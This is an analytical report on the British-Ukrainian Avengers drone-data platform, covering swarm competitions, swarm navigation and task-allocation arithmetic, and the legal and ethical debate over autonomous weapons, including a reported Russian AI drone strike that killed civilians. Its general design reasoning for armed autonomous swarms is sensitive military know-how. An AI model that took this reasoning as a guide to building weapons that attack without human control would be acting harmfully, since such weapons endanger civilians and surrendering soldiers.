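The better chip adds four minutes of flight time, partly because it is lighter. A scout drone's crew would welcome this, but it would not change how they fight. For a first-person-view drone that flies for ten minutes and then explodes, the extra time hardly matters, and the chip's price matters far more.

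The gain is much larger for machines that spend most of their time waiting. Both armies land drones beside roads to ambush passing vehicles. Leaving aside the power needed for the flight, the camera and the radio, the 15-watt computer would drain such a drone's battery in five hours, while the 1.5-watt chip would use about half of it in a day. A camera hidden in a tree line or a ground robot holding a position would benefit in the same way. Downing Street's promise of machines "capable of operating for longer" makes most sense for these uses.

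A chip that uses less energy per calculation could also run a larger, more accurate model on the same battery. Drone makers may value this more than extra flight time.

However, designing a new chip, making samples, correcting mistakes and starting production usually takes two years or more, and drone technology in Ukraine changes every few weeks. A chip that suits only today's AI models could be out of date when it arrives, so the designers would have to allow for future models. The two countries could get results sooner by adapting an existing commercial chip and rewriting its software. Lunden suggests that Britain's universities and research institutes are meant to supply what Ukraine may lack while it is at war, and designing a new chip seems a good example.

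## The British competition for drone-swarm AI

On 25 September 2026, a month after the signing in Kyiv, the British and Ukrainian defence ministries announced how British companies would get access to Avengers. The British Ministry of Defence will hold a competition to choose up to 12 companies, which will use the platform to develop AI for drone swarms. A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks, with few people directing them. Компьютерное Обозрение called this the first competition under the partnership, so the two governments presumably plan more.

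The British Army wants drone swarms because it plans to rely much more on cheap equipment, and it would soon run out of pilots if each cheap drone needed its own. Under its "20-40-40" approach, which Janes describes, only 20% of its equipment is meant to survive a battle. Another 40% is cheap enough that the army can accept losing some of it, and the last 40% is expendable.

### How the selection works

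Companies first submit proposals. The British ministry mainly wants systems that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026), a short article from a small activist outlet, lists four technical areas: recognising targets, making decisions across several drones, completing missions with limited communications, and sharing information between drones and sensors. Компьютерное Обозрение mentions carrying supplies and precision targeting among the uses.

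Reports differ on how open the competition is. Livingstone wrote that the British ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to submit proposals, whereas Компьютерное Обозрение reported that up to 12 would be selected. If the ministry invited only a dozen, all of them could win and there would be hardly any competition. The Ukrainian version is more plausible because it describes the winning proposals as meeting the requirements of both defence ministries.

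Ukraine can reject a company at two stages, when the ministries judge the proposals and at export control. A company can start training models on the platform only after passing both. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that the selection would be finished within a few weeks. YAC News gave the same timeframe for the export control procedures, which looks like a misreading, but the discrepancy affects when any company could have started work.

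Reports of the announcement list access as the prize and do not mention money. A start-up might have to pay its engineers for months of work on a model with no promise that either army will buy it.

### Taskforce RAID

The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), a new unit in the British Ministry of Defence, runs the selection. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and John Healey, then defence secretary, set it up in June 2026 to get AI tools to the armed forces faster. The taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, whose title is Chief of the Defence Staff. In the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, Knighton promised that it would not be "just another piece of window dressing".

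RAID has £100 million from the Defence Investment Plan, the government's long-delayed plan for military spending, according to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. It works on intelligence analysis, the electromagnetic environment, military planning and autonomous systems, and the Avengers competition belongs to only one of these four areas. RAID's funding is small compared with the more than £5 billion for drones and autonomous systems that Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Britain’s Armed Forces Get £5 Billion Drone Upgrade Under New Defense Plan*. RAID's £100 million is also separate from the roughly £100 million that Healey announced as initial funding for land drone swarms, according to Janes.

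RAID's main advantage is probably its freedom from the ministry's standard financial and procedural controls. When Coulter reported on the launch for the start-up news site Sifted, founders and investors still warned that the ministry's slow procurement could undermine the taskforce. They would benefit from faster procurement, but a recent example supported their warning. Applied Intuition, a company working on swarms for the ministry, had made more than 200 test flights and then had to wait for a funding decision because the ministry and the Treasury could not agree on the investment plan, RBC-Ukraine reported.

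The taskforce also soon lost both its political founders. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recounts that Healey resigned over the summer, Wes Streeting replaced Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, and Burnham replaced Starmer. Streeting backed the competition in September, so the changes do not seem to have harmed it much.

### The Defence AI Model Arena

RAID was already sponsoring another competition in September. The Ministry of Defence's tender notice of 3 September, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, invites suppliers to enter AI models in the Defence AI Model Arena, where the ministry compares models on a military task. In this competition, the task is object detection for drones operating over land in a swarm.

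The Arena competition has three stages. In the first, from 16 September to 11 October, suppliers showed how well their models could find objects in a dataset. The second, planned for 14 to 30 October, gave the remaining suppliers more realistic data and brought them together with military users. In the third, due in early 2027, the successful suppliers are to develop their models further. Only companies on the Commercial X Dynamic Market, a standing list of suppliers, can take part.

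| | Avengers competition | Model Arena competition |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 25 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Subject | Recognition, decisions, communications and information sharing in swarms | Computer vision for drones in a swarm |
| Basis of selection | Proposals | Mainly the measured performance of models |
| Data | Avengers frames | "Representative data" and feedback from live exercises |
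| Number of winners | Up to 12 | Not stated |
| Timetable | Selection within weeks, then export control | Stages running into 2027 |

The two competitions are most likely separate, although they have the same sponsor, were announced in the same month and both concern swarms. The ministry did not mention Ukraine or Avengers in the Arena notice, even though Downing Street had announced British access ten days earlier. If the ministry could have offered suppliers combat footage, it had no reason to leave that out of an advertisement to them. The Arena's first stage had also begun nine days before the ministries announced the Avengers competition.

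The same company could enter both, and a good Arena score would be an obvious thing to include in its RAID proposal. The Arena's method is clearly better for choosing a detector, because a model's detection rate on unseen frames is much harder to exaggerate than the claims in a written proposal. It would be less useful for judging how drones coordinate, which test images cannot measure.

### One reconnaissance flight

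Suppose six quadcopters have to search 12 square kilometres for artillery. Each flies at 15 metres a second and films a strip 100 metres wide, so it covers 1,500 square metres a second. One drone would need more than two hours, far longer than its battery lasts. Six drones splitting the area evenly would need about 22 minutes. An operator assigns the area and launches them, and a few minutes later Russian jammers cut the drones off from the operator and from satellite navigation.

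Each drone now has to work out where it is. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed, from which its computer can calculate how far it has flown, but small errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer is off by a constant amount b, the error in position after a time t is

error = ½ × b × t²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravitational acceleration, the drone's estimated position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

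A camera that tracks the ground passing beneath the drone is much more accurate. If its error is 1% of the distance flown, the drone's position estimate is about 200 metres off by the end of the 20-kilometre search. That is still twice the width of the strip, so the drone could miss some fields and search others twice. The drone can correct the error by matching its camera images against stored satellite pictures, though this is difficult over snow or ground that shelling has changed.

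The Avengers frames are of little use for navigation. Annotators have marked howitzers in them, not road junctions, and the ministry anonymises the material, which presumably means removing the coordinates. A company working on navigation needs maps and aerial pictures of the places where its drones will fly.

The frames help most with recognition. A drone that has lost contact with its operator needs an onboard model to identify whether a shape under the trees is a gun. That model also makes it possible for the drones to communicate under jamming, because they can send short reports instead of video. A modest video stream takes about 2 million bits a second, while a report of an object's type, position and time needs about 800 bits, so the drones could send 2,500 reports in place of one second of video.

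Drones in a swarm may still be able to reach one another after losing contact with the operator, because they are closer together. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a drone's signal is 400 times as strong at a neighbour 500 metres away as at an operator 10 kilometres away. A jammer near the drones could still drown out the signal.

Suppose one drone reports a possible howitzer, and a second looks at it from another side. The model finds 70% of real guns and mistakes 10% of wrecks and decoys for guns, and we assume the two drones' errors are independent. If the swarm reports a gun when either drone sees one, it finds 91% of the guns but mistakes 19% of the wrecks and decoys for guns. If both drones must see one, it mistakes only 1% of the wrecks and decoys for guns but finds just 49% of the guns. In practice a second look helps less, because the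 two drones' errors are not really independent.

The swarm also has to work out whether two drones have seen the same gun. If each drone typically misjudges the gun's position by 50 metres, their reports will typically be about 70 metres apart. Two guns 70 metres apart could then look like one gun reported twice. Better navigation would fix this, but a better detector would not. To train a model to combine the drones' views, developers would ideally have video of the same gun from several drones at once, with the time and position of each. The ministry has not said whether the Avengers frames include such video.

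### Agreeing who does what

Without an operator, the drones have to decide among themselves which one goes for the second look. A common method is an auction, in which each drone bids, for example, the minutes of searching it would lose by doing the job, and the lowest bid wins. If the nearest drone is 450 metres away, it needs half a minute each way plus a minute to look, so it bids two minutes. A drone 900 metres away bids three. If the nearest drone would have too little battery left to get home afterwards, it does not bid, and the second drone takes the job.

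An auction can also handle the loss of a drone. The drones regularly send each other a short signal, and if one falls silent for long enough, the rest assume it is gone. If a drone is lost after ten minutes, it leaves about 1.1 square kilometres unsearched. The other five can cover that in about two and a half minutes each, plus the time to fly there.

Jamming makes even simple agreements between drones unreliable. Suppose drone A sends drone B a message that it will take the northern field. A cannot tell whether the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on. No fixed number of messages can guarantee agreement. If one could, the shortest exchange that did so would have to work even when its last message was lost. The drones could then omit that message and still be guaranteed to agree, which contradicts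 the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.

Engineers therefore try to make disagreements harmless. In a search, each drone can be told to cover any field that no other drone has clearly claimed. Two drones may then search the same field, but that wastes only a few minutes and is much better than both skipping it. Disagreements are much more serious if the drones are armed.

Drones cannot learn to coordinate from the Avengers frames, because a picture of a howitzer does not show which drone should inspect it. Developers have to test coordination in simulations and then in flight. But the platform could help indirectly. A company that has measured its model's detection rate on Avengers can make its simulated drones miss targets and raise false alarms at realistic rates. Coordination that works well with perfect detection might fail when the drones miss three guns in ten.

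The UK government's *Competition document* for an older British swarm contest also shows how much else there is to build. It lists onboard recognition alongside mission planning, sensor management, passing information through the network and using that information in decisions. Avengers directly serves the first of the four areas in the September competition, target recognition. A company already good at the other three probably has the most to gain from Avengers.

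### What British trials have shown

British trials have concentrated on the parts that Avengers cannot supply. In February 2026, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, gave Applied Intuition UK a contract for the first phase of the Software Defined Swarms programme. The company leads a consortium with Evolve Dynamics and Rowden, an engineering firm that later became one of RAID's first partners. The consortium is building a test bed for ground-launched swarms that will combine simulation with live flights (Macey, 2026, *Applied Intuition UK to Lead Dstl Consortium for Advanced Drone Swarm Development*).

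Applied Intuition has also demonstrated one operator supervising many drones. Its 200 or more test flights show that the work is well past the design stage, but not how well the drones perform. More informative measures would be how much of an assigned area the drones searched under jamming, how many targets they missed, and how often the operator had to intervene. RBC-Ukraine reported that the British developers had help from Ukraine, so some Ukrainian experience was reaching British swarm projects before the Declaration.

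The British Army tested a different part of the problem, data sharing between allied swarms, in its annual Warfighting Experiment in 2026. The army's *Strength in swarms* reports that British, American and Australian swarms shared data instantly, and calls this the experiment's biggest achievement. This is progress, because drones from different makers often use incompatible message formats. But instant sharing at an exercise is weak evidence that swarms could share data under Russian jamming, which delays or blocks messages.

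According to the UK government, Dstl has separately worked with the army on Project ANVIL, which uses computer vision to identify targets. British developers therefore already had some detectors of their own. Avengers gives them a chance to test those detectors on wartime images, which would be very useful because the detectors could perform worse than expected.

### No named winners by December

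On 25 September 2026, the Ukrainian ministry said that up to 12 British companies would "soon" be able to train on Avengers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. By early December, neither ministry appeared to have named a winner, and there was no public sign that a British company had started training on the platform.

The selection has probably run late, since ten weeks is longer than "a few weeks" usually means. The ministries may instead have chosen the companies and withheld their names to avoid making them targets for Russian hackers. That would be a change for the British government, which named all three companies in the pilot projects on the day of the signing.

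The lack of any visible work on the platform is weaker evidence. If the selection had taken six weeks and Ukrainian export control another month, the first company would have got access around 6 December. A delay of a few weeks at either step would push the start into 2027. The planned merger of Avengers with the Brave1 Dataroom could add to the delay if Ukraine decides to move new users straight to the combined platform.

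On 2 December the British government announced the first awards, to two AI companies, under a different scheme for backing British AI companies, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had welcomed the Avengers competition in September, made the announcement, but the awards are not evidence that RAID has finished choosing its twelve.

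## Autonomous weapons and human control

A model trained on Avengers frames to recognise howitzers can mark one on an officer's screen, keep a drone on course toward one that a pilot has selected, or let a drone search for them by itself. The recognition task is the same in all three cases, but people decide much less in some than in others. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about the minimum that people must decide.

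### Three uses of one detector

In decision support, the model identifies possible targets and a person decides what to do about them. The detector in DELTA works this way. After an operator confirms a gun, the drone crew sent to attack it must find it again with its own camera, so at least two people have looked at it.

In autonomous target search the drone finds the target itself, whereas in terminal guidance the pilot has already chosen it. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a searching drone acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which could mean attacking, sending back coordinates, or circling until someone approves a strike. People lose the choice of target only if the drone is instructed to attack.

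| | Decision support | Terminal guidance | Autonomous search with permission to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person chooses | Whether to attack this object | This object | An area and a kind of target |
| What the model does | Suggests objects | Follows the chosen object | Chooses the object |
| Last human look at the object | When the crew attacks | Seconds before impact | Possibly never |

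Britain has said less than Ukraine about what it wants. Rozouvan's defence source mentioned two functions, decision support and "target identification". Decision support leaves the choice with people, but target identification could happen on an officer's screen or on board a drone. The September competition calls for drone swarms that can recognise targets when communications fail, which suggests that Britain wants both. The British ministry has not said whether those drones may attack the targets they recognise.

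### The law on targeting

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, covers all three uses. Most of its rules on targeting are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which Britain, Ukraine and Russia are all parties. The protocol binds the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use, although it does not mention AI.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. Avengers helps with only part of this. The Ukrainian ministry's list of what the frames show includes only military items, and the ministry has not said how many frames of ambulances or tractors the collection has.

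Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A detector can't judge this, because it draws the same box around a howitzer whether the gun is in an empty field or behind an occupied farmhouse.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that it isn't. This rule is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons, because nobody can call off a drone that has lost its link to its operator. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, but it lands within a minute or so, roughly where they aimed it.

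*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a group of government experts at the United Nations, applies all three of these rules to autonomous weapons. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which existing treaties do not mention.

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can review a rifle once, but it is unclear what counts as new for a drone with an AI model on board. If a company retrains its model every few weeks as Russian equipment changes, the tests behind the first review may be poor evidence of how the tenth version behaves. Reviewing every version would be slow, so a sensible review would set limits, such as a maximum error rate on a fixed set of test frames, and repeat the full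 procedure only when a version fell outside them. Britain does not normally publish its reviews, so outsiders may never learn how it handles retrained models.

### What Britain and Ukraine require

Britain has never promised that a person will approve each strike. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy the British Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, said that the ministry had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, which could mean a person supervising in real time or setting the limits within which the weapon operates.

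The second option is broad. For example, an officer might send a drone to search a two-kilometre square for howitzers for twenty minutes. Setting those limits might be enough human involvement under the British policy, even though no one would see the target before the drone hit it. The policy rules out weapons that roam without limits, but few armies want them.

The ministry issued more practical working rules on AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They apply to systems the ministry buys as well as those it builds. Project teams have to assess ethical risks, refer the most serious to senior people, and show that a system is reliable enough for its task and that its data suits the purpose. The data requirement will be hard to meet for models trained on Avengers, because British companies cannot download the frames. They will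 need either to rely on Ukraine's description of the collection or to have a good set of test footage of their own.

Ukraine's position is less clear. The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The same article says the country has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. Both statements can be true if the prohibition is an instruction to units rather than a published policy. Jamming is worst in the final stage, so a strict reading of the rules would require a person to check the target just as the video breaks up.

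Ukrainian practice seems to have already gone beyond what the prohibition allows. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told *New Scientist* about ten quadcopters that flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut two years ago with no connection to a pilot. He said crews who later flew over the area saw that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his account is the only evidence for the strike. The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has also said that Ukraine is testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting. No one has reported deaths from those tests.

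### The talks in Geneva

The two governments signed the Declaration shortly before the busiest autumn in more than a decade of UN talks on autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by agreeing on the basic elements of a possible set of rules, Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the elements cover human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also shows that some states were dissatisfied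 with the result. The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon in the elements could cover some drones with Avengers models. The chair explained on 4 September, in another United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. Drones sent against a particular enemy formation that people have picked out can fall outside it, but a system falls inside if people name only a class of target and the system decides which objects in that class to attack. A drone told to find and attack howitzers in a certain area is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon, while one that can only do terminal guidance probably is not. A drone with software for both seems to count even when a pilot picks every target,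 because it could search by itself.

Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not require constant human control. It also said nobody should read them as requiring states to share training data. Russia said it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and wanted states to choose their own methods of human control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wanted two measures that the draft of the elements lacked. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use.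 The bus is a lawful target only during the military trips, and a weapon searching for that kind of bus would not detect that those trips had ended.

The full conference met from 16 November to decide whether to turn the elements into a treaty. A General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons had the backing of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. But Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

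On 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with a report from the experts due in 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the agreement a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The campaigners' view fits the text better, because the states have agreed only to keep talking and any of them can still block a treaty in 2028.

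According to Stanciuc, two unnamed EU diplomats told Politico that Britain was among the countries that resisted binding rules. What Britain said in public fits their account. Its delegate welcomed the experts' report in September and asked for a way forward that could "command broad support", but did not ask for a treaty. So no new international rule is likely to restrict what British companies make with Avengers before 2028, and probably not for some time after that.

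### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of the signing in Kyiv, *The New York Times* reported that a Russian drone with an experimental AI system had killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. The dead were a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Both sides of the argument now use the case, often inaccurately. DroneXL, for example, wrote that the drone chose the petrol station on its own.

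The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes an attack aimed at a petrol station. The Ukrainian officials and experts behind the report believe that an operator set the station as the destination and that the drone was to pick the exact point to hit when it got there. Its model had learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded nearby before reaching them.

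The evidence that no pilot was flying the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia is fairly good. Investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia held unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code showing what the drone should recognise. The code is the most important evidence, because a drone that only navigates by comparing the ground with stored images could also have a camera and no antenna. However, all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the attack, and Meduza notes that the article shows no wreckage from the drone that killed the three people.

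If the account is right, the case is poor evidence that models mistake civilians for soldiers, because a person sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and the drone then failed at flying, not at recognition. A human pilot with a working link might have steered around the building and hit the tanks, which could have killed more people. The case is better evidence of a lack of human control after launch, since nobody could see who was standing at the pumps once the drones were in the air, and so nobody could call them off.

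### The case for letting drones finish the job

Hardly anyone has discussed the British deal itself in terms of autonomous weapons. DroneXL did, and supported the deal. *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones*, an entry on a monitoring site run by the OECD, lists the opening of Avengers to Ukrainian companies as a hazard, but an AI program wrote it before the British agreement. The other positions below are about autonomous weapons in general. The joint appeal for binding rules by the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president, reported in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, came out the day after the signing but was about the Geneva conference.

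Ukraine's first argument for autonomous drones is that jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. This makes a drone that needs its pilot useless, and Ukrainian soldiers die because they don't have its support.

There is plainly a military need for autonomy, but it justifies less than supporters of autonomous weapons often suggest. If jamming cuts the link only near the target, a person can still choose the target and let the drone guide itself on the final approach. With an optical fibre, the pilot keeps control all the way. Jamming justifies autonomous search only when it prevents any crew from seeing the target at all. This happens far behind the front, where a drone may have had no usable link for an hour. Autonomy is also useful against mass attacks, because a few pilots can't guide interceptors against hundreds of Shaheds at once. But a Shahed has nobody on board, so a drone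 that attacks one without human approval raises few of the ICRC's objections, provided it doesn't mistake a light aircraft for a Shahed. A good part of the military need is therefore for the least controversial kind of autonomy.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". This prediction is surely right, but it doesn't show that the country is entitled to use those means. It also applies much less to Britain, which is not under attack and has time to test.

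Supporters also say that better data reduces mistakes. In a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, argued that some autonomous weapons might spare more civilians than the alternatives, and that the rule of precautions could then require a commander to choose them. A machine doesn't feel fear or get tired, and it can wait for a clearer view when a soldier in danger would shoot. Millions of real frames should further reduce its mistakes.

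The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) answers the claim that autonomous weapons would be more precise by arguing that promoters of new weapons always promise precision, and that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread devastation. This is a weak reply to the claim that a given strike would be more accurate, because it compares whole wars, and an army that aims at cities will destroy them with any weapon.

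A stronger reply is that militaries strike more often when strikes are cheap and accurate. Suppose pilots make 1,000 attacks and hit the wrong target in 5% of them, or 50 times. If autonomous drones cut the error rate to 2% but carry out 5,000 attacks, they hit the wrong target 100 times, so a lower error rate does not by itself mean fewer dead civilians. Schmitt's side can answer that the extra attacks also destroy more guns that would have shelled towns, and in Ukraine's case that benefit may well outweigh the harm from the extra mistakes.

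DroneXL argues that accountable armies should have the better tools. It accepts that Avengers will train systems with "shrinking human review", but says such systems will reach every front regardless of what the UK signs, so the data should go to armies that have rules of engagement.

The ICRC's general objection is that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that police forces may adopt them. However accountable the British Army is, someone could copy a British model from a cheap drone after a crash. It is also unclear which rules DroneXL means, since neither government has published any for models trained on Avengers.

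Britain would still have had such models if it had refused the data, because the army already had detectors under Project ANVIL. But it would have had to develop and test them on less realistic images, and the ICRC itself wants tests in realistic and varied conditions. A detector that only advises an officer should also work well, so this argument holds even for someone who wants a ban on autonomous search, which makes it the best argument for the deal.

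### The case against

Critics start from the claim that only a human should decide to kill a person. The ICRC calls the alternative "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". A machine does not know what it is doing and cannot show mercy, so in the critics' view the victim is wronged even if the target was lawful.

Landmines are the oldest common example of a weapon that strikes without a person choosing the victim, but most countries have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, so the comparison helps critics of autonomous weapons as much as their opponents. (Ukraine moved to leave that treaty in 2025 because of the war.) Schmitt makes the better argument that people still decide to kill, only earlier, when they choose what to put in the weapon and when to launch it. How convincing this is depends on how much they knew at that point. An officer who launches at a gun that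 a scout drone found two minutes ago has decided to destroy that gun and probably kill its crew, which is a much more specific decision than sending a drone to attack any infantry it meets over the next hour.

Hoskins thinks models trained on Avengers reduce human judgement even in decision support, where they appear to give an operator with thirty video feeds more to judge. Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators take a personal risk when they overrule the machine but not when they agree with it, so they drift into agreeing.

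Hoskins is right about the pressure but goes too far in calling the human check an illusion. An army can measure how well the check works by recording how often operators reject the model's suggestions and by inserting some it knows are false. The check works if operators catch most of the false suggestions, but is worthless if they approve 98% of them. The DELTA detector has been running for years, so Ukraine could have such figures, but it has not published any.

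*Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) raises a related concern that armies will start with a person in control, then remove that control completely under battlefield pressure. The software changes needed to move from decision support to autonomous search do look small. A drone that can already recognise a howitzer and dive at one needs only a new instruction to do both without human approval. This is an argument for a firm rule about that instruction, but not much of one against the recognition software, which armies will build anyway.

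The critics' point about repeated errors is less familiar and, for a shared platform, more serious. Suppose 100 drone pilots each independently have a 2% chance of mistaking a certain harvester for a rocket launcher. If each pilot meets one harvester, they will attack about two in total, and the chance of their attacking ten or more is less than one in 20,000. Now suppose all 100 drones run the same model, which has a 2% chance of always making this mistake. The average is still two harvesters, but there is a 2% chance that the drones attack all 100. Models that different companies train on the same Avengers frames may also share the mistake if it comes from a gap in those frames.

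Engineers reply that they can correct a model once and send the update to every drone, whereas each pilot has to learn separately. This is a real advantage, but it depends on someone noticing the error, and a drone that attacks without a link to its operator sends back no picture of what it hit. To benefit, an army would have to inspect strikes afterward, as the crews near Bakhmut reportedly did.

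Finally, critics say that no one will be held responsible for mistakes. Human Rights Watch's 2015 report *Mind the Gap* argues that commanders are not guilty of war crimes they did not intend and could not foresee, and that it is very hard to hold a programmer or manufacturer liable for what a weapon does in battle. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) concludes that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

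Schmitt replies that someone is always responsible for sending the weapon, and a commander who launches a drone without knowing how it behaves may be reckless. The state also remains responsible for what its forces do and can owe compensation even if nobody is guilty of a crime. The same gap exists for an ordinary missile with a faulty fuse, but autonomy could make it much wider because trained models behave unexpectedly more often than fuses do.

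The British arrangement with Avengers would widen the gap in responsibility. If a British drone destroys an ambulance, the cause might be a frame that a Ukrainian annotator labelled wrongly. The company could not have seen that frame, and the Ukrainian ministry did not design the model. The British ministry accepted the model, and an officer launched the drone relying on that ministry's tests. Each could honestly blame another. The two governments could fix much of this by recording which frames and tests were used for each version of the model, and by naming a person to approve each version for use. The Declaration refers to "joint assurance" but provides for neither measure.

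### A surrendering soldier

Attacking a Russian soldier who has dropped a rifle and raised both hands would be a war crime, as long as the soldier does not fight or try to escape. A detector trained only to find infantry would still label that soldier as infantry. Recognising surrender would require a separate label with thousands of training examples, and even then a distant soldier in a thermal image may be only a few pixels wide, which may be too few to show raised hands.

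With decision support, a person looks at the picture before anyone attacks and may see a soldier's raised hands. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones many times, and the pilots have led them toward Ukrainian lines. With terminal guidance, the pilot can turn the drone away if the link still works. If the link has failed, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 200 metres in about seven seconds, and a soldier who surrenders in that time will probably die, as he would if a shell were already in flight. That is terrible but not unlawful, because the soldier was still fighting when the pilot attacked, and the pilot could do nothing afterward.

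A drone that searches for infantry by itself is much worse. It may find the soldier ten minutes after the surrender, and no one will have looked. Partly for this reason, the ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could be used against people in any realistic combat situation without a serious risk of breaking the law. It also mentions the ban on denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors. Supporters of such drones have no good answer to this case at present. Better detection would make the problem worse, since the drone would find more of the people trying to surrender.

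### A harvester that looks like a gun

From above, a combine harvester with its unloading pipe swung out looks a little like a self-propelled howitzer. The share of a model's howitzer reports that are wrong depends partly on how many farm vehicles are in the area. Suppose a model finds 70% of howitzers, the rate Ukraine reports for all targets, and mistakes 1% of farm vehicles for howitzers. In a strip near the front with 4 howitzers and 10 farm vehicles, it would report an average of 2.8 real howitzers and 0.1 false ones, so about 3% of its reports would be wrong. In farmland further back with 4 howitzers and 200 farm vehicles, it would report an average of 2.8 real howitzers and 2 false ones, so about 42% would be wrong.

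The model performs equally well on the front line and in areas where people are still farming. But an attack based only on its output might be defensible on the front line and would be reckless where people are farming. Test results therefore can't settle whether an army may let the model attack, and a British review based on tests with frontline footage would not cover its use in farmed areas.

A human check helps most when the model misidentifies an object. If a drone classifies a harvester as a military vehicle, an operator can see that it is moving in neat rows across a wheat field, or recognise that it is harvest season. The ICRC's limit to objects that are military by nature protects a bus that soldiers have stopped using, but it does not protect the harvester, because the drone has classified it as a permitted target.

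### A drone that loses its link after launch

If jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, its software must already contain an instruction for what to do. The drone can fly home or crash somewhere harmless, go on to attack a target the pilot has already approved, or search for another target.

The pilot approves an attack after seeing who else is near the target, so the approval becomes less reliable as it ages. A car doing 40 kilometres an hour travels about 80 metres in seven seconds, so the pilot would probably have seen it coming. In 15 minutes it travels 10 kilometres, and what the pilot saw is no longer a guide to who is there. Letting the weapon finish an attack in the last few seconds is therefore easy to defend, but an attack 15 minutes after approval is close to autonomous search, even if the pilot picked the target.

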